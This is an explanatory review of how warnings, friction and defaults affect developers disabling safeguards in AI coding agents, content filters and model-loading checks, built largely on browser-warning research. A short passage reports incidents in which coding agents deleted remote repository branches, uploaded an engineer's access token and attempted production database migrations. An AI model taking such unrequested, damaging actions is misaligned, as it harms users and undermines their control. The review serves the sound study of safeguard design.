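# Whether warnings and friction deter developers from disabling AI safeguards

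## Which safeguards developers can switch off, and how deterrence is measured

AI tools for programmers have safeguards, which are features that block, limit or check risky actions or outputs. Developers can switch many of them off, but toolmakers can discourage this in a few ways. They can show a warning, which names a risk at the moment of decision and leaves the choice to the developer. They can add friction, which is extra effort before an action, such as a typed confirmation or a request to an administrator. They can also choose the default, the setting that applies unless the user changes it. Most research on these measures involves web browsers and older programming tools. Since 2025, some has involved AI coding agents, in which a language model edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer.

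Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug. The agent has changed two files and now needs to run the project's tests. In Manual mode, it stops and asks whether to run `npm test`. Anthropic's documentation lists four answers. "Yes" runs the command once. The second option runs it and saves a rule that lets similar test commands run in that project without asking. The third runs it and switches the session to auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the developer's place and routine prompts stop. The fourth is "No". Claude Code also has a bypass mode, in which the agent never asks for approval, but the developer has to enable it when starting the session.

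Running a test suite is a routine programming task, but two of the four answers change what the agent may do later without asking.

### What the safeguards protect against

An approval prompt is an agent's request for permission to take one action. It guards against the agent doing something its user did not want. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log: one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted migrations against a production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager models. Prompt injection is a different danger, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them.

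A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox mode, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it has to stop and ask. By default, Codex can write only within the active workspace and has no network access, and it asks before going past either limit. If a developer turns off the prompts but keeps the sandbox, a bad command can still wreck the project but do little damage outside it. Another setting removes both the prompts and the sandbox, and OpenAI marks it "not recommended". A survey that asked developers only whether they had "turned off approvals" would not distinguish between these two choices.

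Content filters check the text going into and out of a model hosted on a provider's servers. They protect against abusive or dangerous material, and some also look for attempts to talk the model out of its restrictions. By default, Microsoft blocks anything its classifiers rate as medium or high severity for hate, sexual content, self-harm or violence. Any customer can move the thresholds, but turning the filters partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 because the models are safe enough without them. A few protections, such as those for child safety, are locks, meaning safeguards that the individual developer cannot switch off. A Gemini developer with no adjustable filter running may therefore never have thought about it, while a Microsoft customer in the same position has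 had to apply.

Checks on loading model files guard against hidden code. Developers share trained models as files, and opening one can run code that a stranger put inside. *BC-Breaking Change*, a post by mikaylagawarecki on the developer forum of the machine-learning library PyTorch, explains that PyTorch used to load files through Python's pickle module, which rebuilds saved objects by following instructions in the file. Those instructions can import and execute any function. The post cites an intern at ByteDance who attacked large training runs partly by putting such code into saved models. Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default loads only what its *torch.load* lists as acceptable: arrays of numbers, simple types, dictionaries and whatever else the developer has expressly allowed. A file that fails the check produces an error message, the wording of which appears in a patch kept by the Linux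 distribution Fedora. The message begins with a way around the check that "will likely succeed", followed by a warning that this can lead to arbitrary code execution and advice to use it only for files from a trusted source.

Open-source image generators often include an output filter, a small classifier that checks each finished picture for nudity or violence. According to Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the documentation for one such generator, every image is returned with a flag, or with an empty value if no check could be done. Replicate hosts such models and, according to its *Safety checking*, keeps the filter on for people who make images on its website but lets developers disable it when they call the models from their own programs.

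### Who bears the risk

A developer who switches off an approval prompt or a sandbox is usually the person using the tool, so the first things at risk are their own machine, passwords and work. A production database is an exception, since it normally serves other people. A developer who removes a content filter or an output filter is more often building a product for other people, who then see the output.

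The wording of warnings reflects this difference. In *Lesson 9 official topic*, a thread on the forum of the machine-learning course fast.ai, one poster passed on a simpler way to remove the filter from an image generator. The poster added that it was for experimentation and research, not for production services, demos or "anything facing the public", and that public use might breach the licence. The poster was asking readers to hold back mainly for the sake of strangers, whereas a warning about a developer's own laptop can appeal to self-interest. The two kinds of warning probably don't work equally well, but that is a guess, and evidence about developers protecting themselves does not settle it.

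### How long a safeguard stays off

"Disabling" a safeguard can remove it for very different lengths of time. One approval usually lets one action through, but in Claude Code, choosing "don't ask again" for a file edit approves edits until the session ends.

An allow rule, a saved setting that approves a class of actions in advance, lasts much longer. A rule saved from Claude Code's prompt for a shell command applies to every future session in the same repository. A rule's breadth matters as much as its lifetime. A rule that covers `git log` lets the agent read a project's history, while one that covers every command beginning with `git` also lets it discard or publish work. Anthropic reports that many users set up blanket rules "for convenience", some broad enough to let the agent run any code. These users see few prompts even though they never turned prompts off.

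Bypass mode in Anthropic's Claude Code nominally applies to a single session. The first time developers use it, they see a dialog in which they must accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks to continue. If they decline, the program exits. If they accept, Claude Code saves the answer and skips the dialog in later sessions.

If a developer turns off a safeguard in the configuration, every new session starts with it off. Codex users can turn one off for a single run with a flag or persistently with a line in a saved file, and researchers who record only the tool's state on one day cannot tell which method was used. Teams often keep settings files in the shared repository, so one person's edit applies to everyone. Claude Code, however, ignores bypass mode when it is set in those project files and honours it in the user's own settings, which stops a downloaded project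 from turning off the prompts for whoever opens it.

Removing the component is the most lasting way to disable a safeguard. If a developer ships an image application without its output filter, the filter stays out across sessions, with no further prompt, until someone puts it back. The application's users probably never learn that it existed.

Defaults complicate this because current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor in auto mode, so a developer may see hardly any prompts without having disabled anything.

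### Noticing, heeding and keeping a safeguard on

Researchers could test a warning on bypass mode in three ways: by asking developers afterwards whether they noticed it, by checking the logs to see whether they heeded it on that occasion, or by checking a month later whether the approval prompts are still on. A paper might call any of these "effectiveness", but they can easily give different results. One developer reads and understands the warning but goes ahead, perhaps sensibly, because the agent is running in a disposable container. Another backs out on Monday but turns on bypass mode on Thursday, with a deadline close, so a study that ended on Tuesday would have recorded a success. A third leaves the prompts on for years but approves them all unread, which is a perfect result by the last measure even though the prompts provide no protection.

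In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) define security software as usable if the people who need it reliably learn which security tasks they have to perform, can work out how to perform them, avoid dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough with the interface to keep using it. Awareness and continued use are separate conditions, so a program can meet one and fail the other. Whitten and Tygar also point out that if researchers tell participants to carry out a security task, they can't learn whether the participants would have realised on their own that it needed doing. A laboratory test of warnings has the same problem when participants know that the test is about warnings.

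### Why the approval rate says little about protection

Browser studies mostly report the clickthrough rate, the share of warnings after which people go ahead anyway. Adherence is the share after which people do what the warning advises. The two rates add up to 100% when a warning gives one piece of advice and people can only follow it or go ahead.

Unlike a warning, an approval prompt also appears before harmless commands and usually gives no advice. Approving a harmless command is correct, so judging a reviewer, human or machine, takes two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of safe actions the reviewer rejects, and the missed-danger rate is the share of dangerous actions the reviewer approves. Anthropic uses the same two rates for its automated reviewer and calls the second the false-negative rate.

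These can differ greatly from the approval rate. In a hypothetical example, an agent produces 1,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous, and two reviewers each approve 970 and reject 30.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Dangerous commands rejected | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Safe commands rejected | 20 of 990 | 30 of 990 |
| Missed-danger rate | 0% | 100% |
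| False-positive rate | 2.0% | 3.0% |

A log of approvals cannot show the difference between the two reviewers, but the first stops every command that should be stopped, while the second gives no more protection than bypass mode and also holds up 30 harmless commands.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Write *d* for the share of prompts that are dangerous, *m* for the missed-danger rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then

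approval rate = *d* × *m* + (1 − *d*) × (1 − *f*).

When *d* is 1%, catching every dangerous command instead of none lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. The rest of the rate depends almost entirely on how the reviewer treats safe commands. The approval rate proves that a reviewer missed dangerous commands only when the reviewer rejected fewer prompts than there were dangerous commands. For example, someone who approves 99.5% of these 1,000 prompts has rejected five, so they must have missed at least five of the ten dangerous ones. Anthropic's report that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts therefore doesn't show on its own that users are careless. Showing that requires a test with known dangers, such as the experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, where paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

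Longer-lasting forms of disabling distort the approval rate further. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 prompts are routine test runs, all approved, and the first reviewer saves an allow rule for them. The remaining 400 prompts contain the same 30 rejections, so the approval rate drops from 97% to 92.5%. The reviewer looks more careful, even though their judgements haven't changed. A developer who switches to bypass mode no longer gets prompts, so the average covers only the developers who still do.

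### Security as a secondary task

Whitten and Tygar studied PGP 5.0, an email encryption program, and most of their participants failed to sign and encrypt a message in 90 minutes. They partly attributed this to what they called the unmotivated user property. People sit down to send email or browse the web, and they want security to be in place while they do it. They put off learning about security or assume that it works, and they may give it up if it is too annoying.

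Those participants were new to cryptography, and developers are a different population. Whitten and Tygar note that programmers take abstract access rules for granted, so a developer should find an allow rule easier to understand than an ordinary computer user would. But skill doesn't give people the motivation to use security tools. *Usability is not enough*, a later essay on why people resist even well-designed security tools, adds that such tools seem to do nothing when they work well.

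A developer using a coding agent is in a similar position. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code asked before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this a safe default, but said it kept developers from starting a large task and walking away, and that some of them bypassed the checks. Each interruption takes time, and the developer notices the delay. In the invented example, only one prompt in a hundred brings a benefit, and that benefit is that something bad doesn't happen. False positives make a safeguard less worthwhile because they delay work for no benefit. Replicate says it lets developers turn off its image filter because the filter sometimes flags safe pictures.

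## Evidence from web browsers on warning design and extra clicks

Browser warnings also interrupt people in the middle of other tasks, and browsers can count each warning shown and each click that follows. Researchers working with Google and Mozilla have used those counts to study millions of real decisions. The studies cover browser users in general, presumably including some developers, so the findings apply to developers only by analogy.

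### What the warnings mean, and how often they are wrong

A malware warning appears when someone tries to open a site that Google's Safe Browsing service lists as a source of malicious programs. A phishing warning appears when the service lists a site as trying to trick visitors, for example into giving up a password. Both warnings fill the whole page and urge the user to leave. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, treat false alarms from this service as negligible. If so, nearly everyone who clicks through is heading to a dangerous site, and the ideal clickthrough rate is close to 0%.

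A certificate warning, also called an SSL warning after the older name of the protocol that encrypts web traffic, concerns the connection rather than the site. A website proves its identity with a certificate from an authority the browser trusts. If the browser can't validate the certificate, someone on the network may be posing as the site to read or alter what the user sends. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), mention Chinese internet users who saw these warnings during attacks on Google and GitHub.

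The check can also fail without an attack, because the site's owner let the certificate expire or set up the server wrongly, or because a Wi-Fi login page intercepted the connection. The browser usually can't distinguish these cases from an attack, so it shows the same warning. According to earlier research that Akhawe and Felt cite, a fifth of the thousand most popular SSL sites triggered a false warning because they were misconfigured. Nobody knows the true rate of attacks, but Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember* (2016), believe that false alarms are much more common.

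A person who clicks through a certificate warning may thus be making the right decision. Designers disagree about whether people should turn back from false alarms. Some want them to, because losing visitors pushes site owners to get valid certificates. Others want the warning to be informative enough that people go through every false alarm and stop at every attack. Akhawe and Felt set a target clickthrough rate of 0% for all certificate warnings, on the understanding that browsers should also show fewer false ones. Under either target, the clickthrough rate doesn't measure how many people decided correctly, and the approval rate of a coding agent's prompts has the same weakness.

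### Clickthrough rates in Firefox and Chrome

Security experts had long assumed that users ignore warnings. In a well-known line, Felten and McGraw wrote that, offered security or dancing pigs, "the user will pick dancing pigs every time". Akhawe and Felt tested the assumption with telemetry, the usage data that browsers send back from people who agree to share it. Between late April and early July 2013, they collected 25.4 million impressions (single showings of a warning), counting only warnings that the user could bypass.

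| Warning | Firefox clickthrough | Chrome clickthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of the six browser warnings, which is hard to reconcile with the old view that people ignore security warnings. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning, which most users ignored.

The six figures are not equally reliable. Firefox's certificate rate is based on 10,976 impressions from pre-release versions of the browser, compared with 16.7 million for Chrome's. Akhawe and Felt had to limit the sample because Firefox had also been counting warnings inside frames, which are smaller pages embedded in a larger one. With those included, the clickthrough rate was 4.3%. A user who never noticed a warning in a frame was counted as not clicking through, so the low rate came partly from warnings that people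 may not have seen.

Chrome's clickthrough rate on malware warnings also varied from 11.2% to 24.9% depending on the week, while Firefox's stayed within one percentage point of its monthly average. Akhawe and Felt suspect the cause is a difference in what triggers the warning. If a well-known news site accidentally loaded an advertisement from a listed domain, Chrome covered the whole page with a malware warning, which readers who trusted the site may not have believed. Firefox blocked the advertisement and showed no warning. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (2014), a later study of the Chrome warning by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, puts the average clickthrough rate at about a fifth.

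Everyone in the sample had opted in to sharing data, which only about 1% of Firefox users had done. Akhawe and Felt think these volunteers may be more likely than most users to click through dialogs. If so, the true clickthrough rates are even lower.

### Signs that some people read the warning

Chrome's certificate warning named the specific problem in its first paragraph. Users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer, 62.8% of those about a certificate issued for a different site name, and 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. These rates would probably be closer together if nobody read the text.

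Another possible explanation is that untrusted issuers turn up mostly on unimportant sites that people would visit whatever the warning said. Akhawe and Felt reject this because Firefox showed no such pattern. Firefox put the details in a second dialog, where 80% to 88% of people confirmed, whichever of the common errors they had. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because those people had already clicked twice to reach the dialog, and anyone whom a particular error might have put off could have left by then.

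Other measurements suggest that only a minority paid close attention. In 21.3% of cases, people who opened Firefox's second dialog unticked a box that would have saved their decision permanently, which takes some thought. But users opened Chrome's "Help me understand" link for only 1.6% of warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". Chrome users also decided quickly. Of those who clicked through, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, and of those who left, 47% did so within 3.5 seconds. Almost no one will therefore see information that a designer puts behind a link, and the visible text has to make its point within a couple of seconds.

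### Why Chrome users clicked through twice as often

The 37-point gap between the two certificate warnings could have come from their design or from differences between the browsers' users, and a toolmaker controls only the design. Akhawe and Felt considered five explanations: the number of clicks, the look of the warning, the sites where people saw it, how each browser remembered decisions, and the kinds of people who used each browser.

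Akhawe and Felt thought differences between Chrome and Firefox users could account for only a few points of the 37-point gap, since the same users produced much smaller gaps on malware and phishing warnings. The mix of sites could account for more. Chrome didn't let anyone click past certificate errors on certain sensitive sites, such as PayPal, so its rate excluded those errors. Firefox users could still click through on those sites but perhaps seldom did, which would have lowered Firefox's rate. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this explains at most 15 of the 37 points.

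Clickthrough rates in Firefox and Chrome can differ even when users visit the same pages, because the browsers remembered decisions differently. By default, Firefox permanently saved a user's decision to proceed past a warning, while Chrome asked again. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who meets two sites with faulty certificates, leaves the first and visits the second nine times. In Firefox, she sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, she sees ten and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%.

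Weinberger and Felt later tested this in Chrome by randomly assigning users to six policies, under which the browser remembered a decision until it restarted or for a fixed period of one day to three months. Across 1.6 million impressions, adherence ranged from 56% to 70% depending on the policy. They concluded that this setting alone could put Chrome well ahead of Firefox or well behind it, and that researchers should account for it when comparing browsers. The same caution applies to coding agents, where routine approvals covered by saved allow rules aren't counted.

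Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues directly tested the effect of a warning's appearance in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014). They built a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome and randomly assigned users to see it, Chrome's own warning, or one of five other variants. They recorded 130,754 warning impressions over ten days in August 2013.

| Warning shown in Chrome | Clickthrough |
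|---|---|
| Chrome's own | 67.9% |
| Chrome's own, with a policeman | 68.9% |
| Chrome's own, with a criminal | 66.5% |
| Chrome's own, with a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of Firefox's | 56.1% |
| Copy of Firefox's, without its human figure | 55.9% |
| Copy of Firefox's, in Google's house style | 55.8% |

The faces were included because psychologists had found that people behave more cooperatively when a picture seems to watch them, but they made almost no difference. Restyling the buttons and colours to match Google's other products had no effect either. Switching to the whole Firefox design lowered clickthrough by 12 percentage points, about a third of the gap between the browsers. The copy lacked Firefox's final confirmation dialog, at which about 15% of people turned back. Felt and colleagues estimate that adding it might have lowered the rate by a further 8 points, which would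 mean that design explains between a third and a half of the gap.

The researchers couldn't say which part of the Firefox design was responsible. The remaining candidates were its wording, layout and default button.

### Extra clicks

In 2013, Firefox users had to click three times to get past a certificate warning: on "I Understand the Risks", on a button that opened a second dialog, and on a confirmation button there. Chrome users had to click only once. Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks kept Firefox users safer.

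One of their reasons is that 84% of the people who made the first two clicks also made the third. The other comes from the malware and phishing warnings, where Chrome was the browser that required more clicks. It hid its "proceed" link behind an "Advanced" link, so proceeding took two clicks, compared with one in Firefox. Chrome's designers expected this to be a strong deterrent, but Chrome users clicked through both warnings more often than Firefox users did. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see a warning, perhaps from the address or the general look of the page, and that further clicks rarely make them reconsider. They add that extra steps might deter people if they were difficult enough.

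The comparison between malware warnings is weak evidence, because the browsers differed in many ways besides the number of clicks. The randomised experiment from August 2013 is stronger evidence. In it, Chrome users had to click twice to get past a copy of Firefox's warning, and 98% of those who made the first click also made the second. The extra click alone therefore deterred almost nobody who had already made the first.

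The two-click design hid the button for proceeding until the user clicked "I Understand the Risks", so some people may have left because they saw no way through. They would count as adhering to the warning, and the 98% figure excludes them. The experiment couldn't measure this effect because it had no version with the same text and layout but a visible button. The hidden button may therefore have contributed to the 12-point improvement, even though Felt and colleagues rule it out as a cause.

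The kind of step also matters. Firefox's last dialog stopped about 15% of the people who reached it, far more than the 2% who gave up between the two clicks in the copy. It opened in a separate window, listed the technical errors and asked whether to remember the decision, so people had more to take in. In their 2015 paper, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues put the benefit of extra steps at 2% to 15%, depending on how complex each step is. They suggest that extra steps may work by requiring effort, by keeping people in front of the warning longer, or by giving the impression that the browser disapproves of an option it has hidden.

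Hurdles burden users needlessly when the warning is a false alarm. In the laboratory study *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009), some participants found Firefox's warning so complicated that they asked to use a different browser.

### Promoting the safe choice

Chrome's designers next tried to improve the warning itself. They mainly wanted people to understand the threat and decide for themselves. Failing that, they wanted people to take the safe option.

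To make the warning easier to understand, they rewrote the text. The old version said the site's certificate came from an issuer the computer's operating system didn't trust. The new one was headed "Your connection is not private" and warned that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages and credit cards. On a standard readability formula, the text's reading level fell from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh grade.

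To increase adherence, they used what they call opinionated design, meaning visual cues that favour one option, so users could recognise the recommendation without reading the text. They made the button for returning to safety bright blue and changed the option to proceed to a dark grey text link that appeared only after a click on "Advanced".

In the summer of 2014, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested the warning's text and layout separately on users of pre-release Chrome, showing each version of the warning between 4,000 and 4,700 times.

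| Text | Layout | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text added 1.2 points, and the new layout added another 26. Yellow, a standard colour for caution, did worse than grey, although the designers had expected it to do better.

This experiment gives the clearest evidence in the browser literature that design affects what people do, but the new layout combined three changes. It made the safe button more prominent, made the other option less attractive and hid that option behind a click. If an extra click has an effect of between 2% and 15%, most of the gain probably came from the look of the two options, but Felt, Ainslie and colleagues didn't test the look and the click separately. The old layout with the new text also had a slightly larger "proceed" button, so the text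 may have helped a little more than the figures show.

The improvement lasted after Google released the grey version to all users. Adherence rose from 37% in the last month of the old warning to 62% after the change, each measured over more than 20 million impressions, and was still 61% around the end of the year. An effect due only to novelty would have faded by then, although most users saw no more than one certificate warning a month and had little chance to get used to it.

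Comprehension hardly improved. In a separate survey with 7,537 responses, people saw the text of one of five browser warnings in a neutral layout. They were asked whether ignoring the error while checking email might lead to malware on their computer or a hacker reading their email. With the old Chrome text, 37.7% correctly chose the hacker, and with the new text 49.2% did. Guessing would have produced 50%.

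They did no better at identifying which information was at risk. For a warning about a bank's website, the correct answer was bank statements, and 18% chose it with either Chrome text. Most picked "all of the above", which included the documents on their own computer. They sensibly rated an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a film site, but they did so whichever text they saw.

Chrome got many more people to turn back without getting them to understand why. Whether that made them safer depends on how many warnings were about real attacks, and Felt, Ainslie and colleagues couldn't tell which ones were. Adherence may have risen equally for attacks and false alarms, or mostly for false alarms. Promoting the cautious option is easy to defend when a mistake could expose someone's email or bank account and turning back only means missing one website, but it would be harder to defend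 if people lost more by turning back.

### Technical skill

Developers know more about computers than the average browser user, so they might take warnings more seriously or less. Akhawe and Felt had no information about users' skills, so they treated running Linux and using a pre-release version of a browser as signs of skill. Browser makers intend pre-release versions for advanced users and web developers, but Akhawe and Felt say they didn't check whether the people who use them are more skilled.

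| Warning | Windows | Mac | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox malware | 7.1% | 11.2% | 18.2% |
| Firefox phishing | 8.9% | 12.5% | 34.8% |
| Firefox certificate | 32.5% | 39.3% | 58.7% |
| Chrome malware | 23.5% | 16.6% | 13.9% |
| Chrome phishing | 17.9% | 17.0% | 31.0% |
| Chrome certificate | 71.1% | 68.8% | 64.2% |

In Firefox, Linux users clicked through all three warnings more often than Windows users, although the certificate figure comes from a Linux sample of only 58. In Chrome, they did so only for the phishing warning, and they clicked through the malware warning much less often. That is odd if skill makes people more willing to click through warnings, because Linux users are also at less risk from malware.

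Results for pre-release users were also inconsistent. People who ran Chrome's daily test version clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, more than double the rate for the standard version. Firefox users clicked through about 7% of malware warnings in both the daily and standard versions. In both browsers, users of the daily version clicked through certificate warnings somewhat more often than users of the standard version.

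Akhawe and Felt suggest that advanced users may feel confident in their computers' security, be curious about blocked sites or find warnings patronising. Confidence could be justified for malware on Linux, but Linux offers no extra protection against phishing, where the difference was largest. They also cite an interview study by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues with the opposite pattern, in which "advanced" participants said they wouldn't click through a certificate warning on a bank's website and "novices" said they would. That study had only 20 participants and relied on what they said they would do. On this evidence, greater skill sometimes goes with ignoring warnings, but that isn't enough to predict how a group of developers would respond to a particular warning.

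### Why laboratory studies found worse results

The pessimism about warnings had come from laboratory experiments. Sunshine and colleagues showed 100 people a certificate warning while they looked up information online. When the site was their own bank, 55% of Firefox 3 users clicked through the warning, as did 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7. On a university library's site, the rates ranged from 60% to 100%. Sotirakopoulos, Hawkey and Beznosov (2011) repeated the experiment with a more representative group and found rates of 80% for Firefox 3.5 and 72% for Internet Explorer 7.

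In the field study the rate for Firefox was 33%. Mozilla had reworded the warning between the two studies, so their results aren't exactly comparable. But when Sotirakopoulos and colleagues asked their participants why they had continued past the warning, over 40% cited the laboratory setting. Some had felt safe there, and others had wanted to finish their assigned task. The researchers concluded that the setting had inflated both their own results and those of Sunshine and colleagues.

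In a 2007 experiment, Schechter and colleagues had people log in to a bank's website and replaced the normal page with a warning. Some participants used their own passwords, and so had something to lose, while the rest played a role with made-up passwords. Overall, 53% continued past the warning, compared with 36% of those using their own passwords.

Laboratory studies were still useful for comparing warning designs, but their absolute rates were misleading. Sunshine and colleagues found that Firefox 3's warning stopped far more people than Firefox 2's, and field experiments in Chrome later confirmed that design matters. Tests of coding agents that rely on paid testers may also produce misleading rates, because a tester, like a laboratory participant, has a task to finish and may not expect real harm.

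### More recent field research

Telemetry records what people did but not why. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (Malkin, Egelman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about their reasons just after they had met a real warning. Users gave many different reasons, which depended on the situation. No single fault explained most of the bad decisions, not even habituation (the fall in attention as people see the same message repeatedly). The researchers expect further progress to come from clearing up many small misunderstandings.

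Google has decided to turn on an additional warning for all Chrome users, while limiting how often each of them sees it. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that Chrome would require the user's permission before a first visit to any public site without an encrypted connection, starting with version 154 in October 2026. The warning had been optional since 2022. Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning* confirms that certificate warnings are not changing. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one of the new warnings a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. To limit the number, Chrome does not repeat the warning for sites that a user visits regularly.

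Chrome also doesn't show the new warnings for private addresses, such as a company's internal pages or a device on the local network. Thompson and colleagues write that people who often use such addresses, including web developers, would otherwise see many more warnings. Anyone can still turn the warnings off in Chrome's settings. The announcement reports how often the warnings appeared, but not how often people clicked through them.

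### From browser users to developers

The effect of layout seems the most likely of these findings to hold for developers, because it didn't depend on people understanding the threat. The closest thing to a browser warning in a coding agent is the dialog that Claude Code shows before a developer first uses bypass mode. It appears rarely, describes a risk, and has the same cautious answer for everyone. Making that answer more prominent might well lead more developers to back out. However, the browser experiments don't show how many would, and a text terminal gives a designer fewer layout options than a web page.

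Ordinary approval prompts are a poor match for browser warnings. Chrome could steer everyone towards leaving because users usually lose little by leaving a website. If a coding agent steered developers towards "No", those who complied would mostly block their own work, since 990 of the 1,000 commands in the invented example were harmless. Approval prompts can also appear much more often. Most Chrome users saw a certificate warning at most once a month, whereas Claude Code originally asked before every file write and shell command.

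Small amounts of friction probably deter developers even less than they deterred browser users. Someone who clicks through a certificate warning gets access to one page, or to one site for as long as the browser remembers the decision. A developer who disables approval prompts may save time in every later session, which can justify a few more clicks. Many safeguards also have no warning page. If a developer can switch one off with a flag or a line in a settings file, designers can't add friction by rearranging buttons, and finding the right line takes almost no effort once a colleague has shared it.

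Developers can also switch to another tool, as some participants in the Sunshine study wanted to do. A toolmaker that looked only at its own logs would see fewer people disabling the safeguard and could miss that some developers had left.

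## Why repeated warnings lose attention

People pay less attention to a message when it is repeated, even if they understood it the first time. This habituation matters more for coding agents than for browsers because approval prompts can appear very often.

### How habituation works

According to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it and unconsciously compare later warnings with that model. If a later warning matches, they rely on the model and look less closely at the screen.

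If no warning appears for a while, a developer's mental model of the warning fades, so the next one seems partly new and draws more attention. One day is usually too short for attention to recover fully. Changing the warning's appearance can also bring attention back, because the warning no longer matches the mental model.

Habituation to one message can spread to others that look like it, including ones the person has never seen. A developer might therefore give little attention to the first prompt asking to delete a database if it has the same layout as a hundred earlier prompts asking to run tests.

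Habituation is different from habit. A habit is a learned response to a cue that gets people something, such as pressing Enter at a prompt to make the agent continue. Habituation, as Vance and colleagues explain, affects attention, happens without awareness and requires no action. Swapping the positions of "Yes" and "No" might break the habit of pressing one key, but people might still not read the message.

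### Disbelief and justified trust

People may adhere to a warning less over time because they have learned that it is usually false, so a fall in adherence doesn't prove habituation. Weinberger and Felt trace this "false alarm effect" to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who wrote in 1984 that every false alarm makes a warning system less credible. Someone affected this way may read the whole warning and not believe it.

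Habituation, disbelief and growing trust can all produce faster decisions and more approvals. A developer who has checked 200 of an agent's commands and found no problems has a reason to check the next one less carefully. Whether that trust is justified depends on how often the agent does something dangerous and how much damage that would do.

Habituation and trust in the agent should respond differently to a change, though. A new colour or a weekend away may restore attention, but neither shows how often the warning is right. If the text suddenly describes something dangerous, a habituated person is likely to miss it, while a person who reads prompts but trusts the agent can still notice.

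Few early studies made such comparisons. Vance and colleagues reviewed eleven studies. Seven had only inferred habituation, for example because participants who ignored a warning also said they recognised it. All eleven took place in a single session.

### Brain scans and a three-week field test

*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used brain scans to study how people habituate to warnings. The abstract, quoted in Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015), reports a "dramatic drop" in activity in the brain's visual processing centres after only the second exposure to a warning. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements.

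Vance and colleagues extended this work to five consecutive days. Fifteen people spent half an hour a day in a scanner, rating the severity of images on a screen, while an eye tracker counted fixations, the points where their gaze came to rest. They saw 40 security warnings four times each day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest appeared once with a symbol, once on a red background, once with a jiggle and once with a zoom. The researchers mixed in images of ordinary software, some of them new each day, to separate habituation from tiredness.

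The average number of fixations fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline, and the scans showed no significant recovery on the last day. Within a day, fixations fell by about 0.31 with each repetition of a fixed warning and by about 0.20 with each repetition of one whose appearance changed. Over the whole week, they fell by 0.115 and 0.091 per viewing. Changing the appearance therefore slowed the decline by about a third within a day but only a fifth across days.

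People who look less at a familiar warning don't necessarily make worse decisions, since they may recognise it and already know the safe answer. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a three-week field test with 102 students, who used their own Android phones. Every weekday, the students picked, installed and ranked three apps from an app store, without knowing that the researchers ran it. Before each download, a screen listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked for any of four permissions, such as permission to delete their photos, and the students first had to pass a quiz on these rules.

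The students saw just under five permission screens a day, and more than a third of the screens included a forbidden permission. The share of students who rejected forbidden permissions fell from 87% to 55% among those whose screen always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose screen kept changing, who also started at 87%.

No student was harmed by accepting a forbidden permission, so students may have learned to disbelieve the warning. Vance and colleagues answer that neither group was harmed, yet the group with changing screens did much better. That is a good reason to attribute the 21-point gap to attention. The groups also started level, which suggests that the unusual designs weren't simply more alarming. A break of a day or more also roughly doubled the odds of a correct rejection, although that estimate is imprecise. But their argument doesn't explain the 11-point fall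 among students with changing screens, which could reflect disbelief, boredom with the task or habituation to the changes themselves.

Warnings whose design changed kept much of their advantage for three weeks. That is far longer than most tests in this field last, but short compared with the time a developer may use a tool. This result also required 16 designs, rotated in sets of four. A coding agent that runs in a text terminal could vary colour and wording but couldn't easily copy the animations.

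### Making people deal with the text

Designers can also stop people from continuing until they have dealt with the important part of a message. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested several ways of doing this. One design required people to sweep the mouse across the key text, and another made them retype it. Others kept the risky button inactive while an animation drew the eye to the text.

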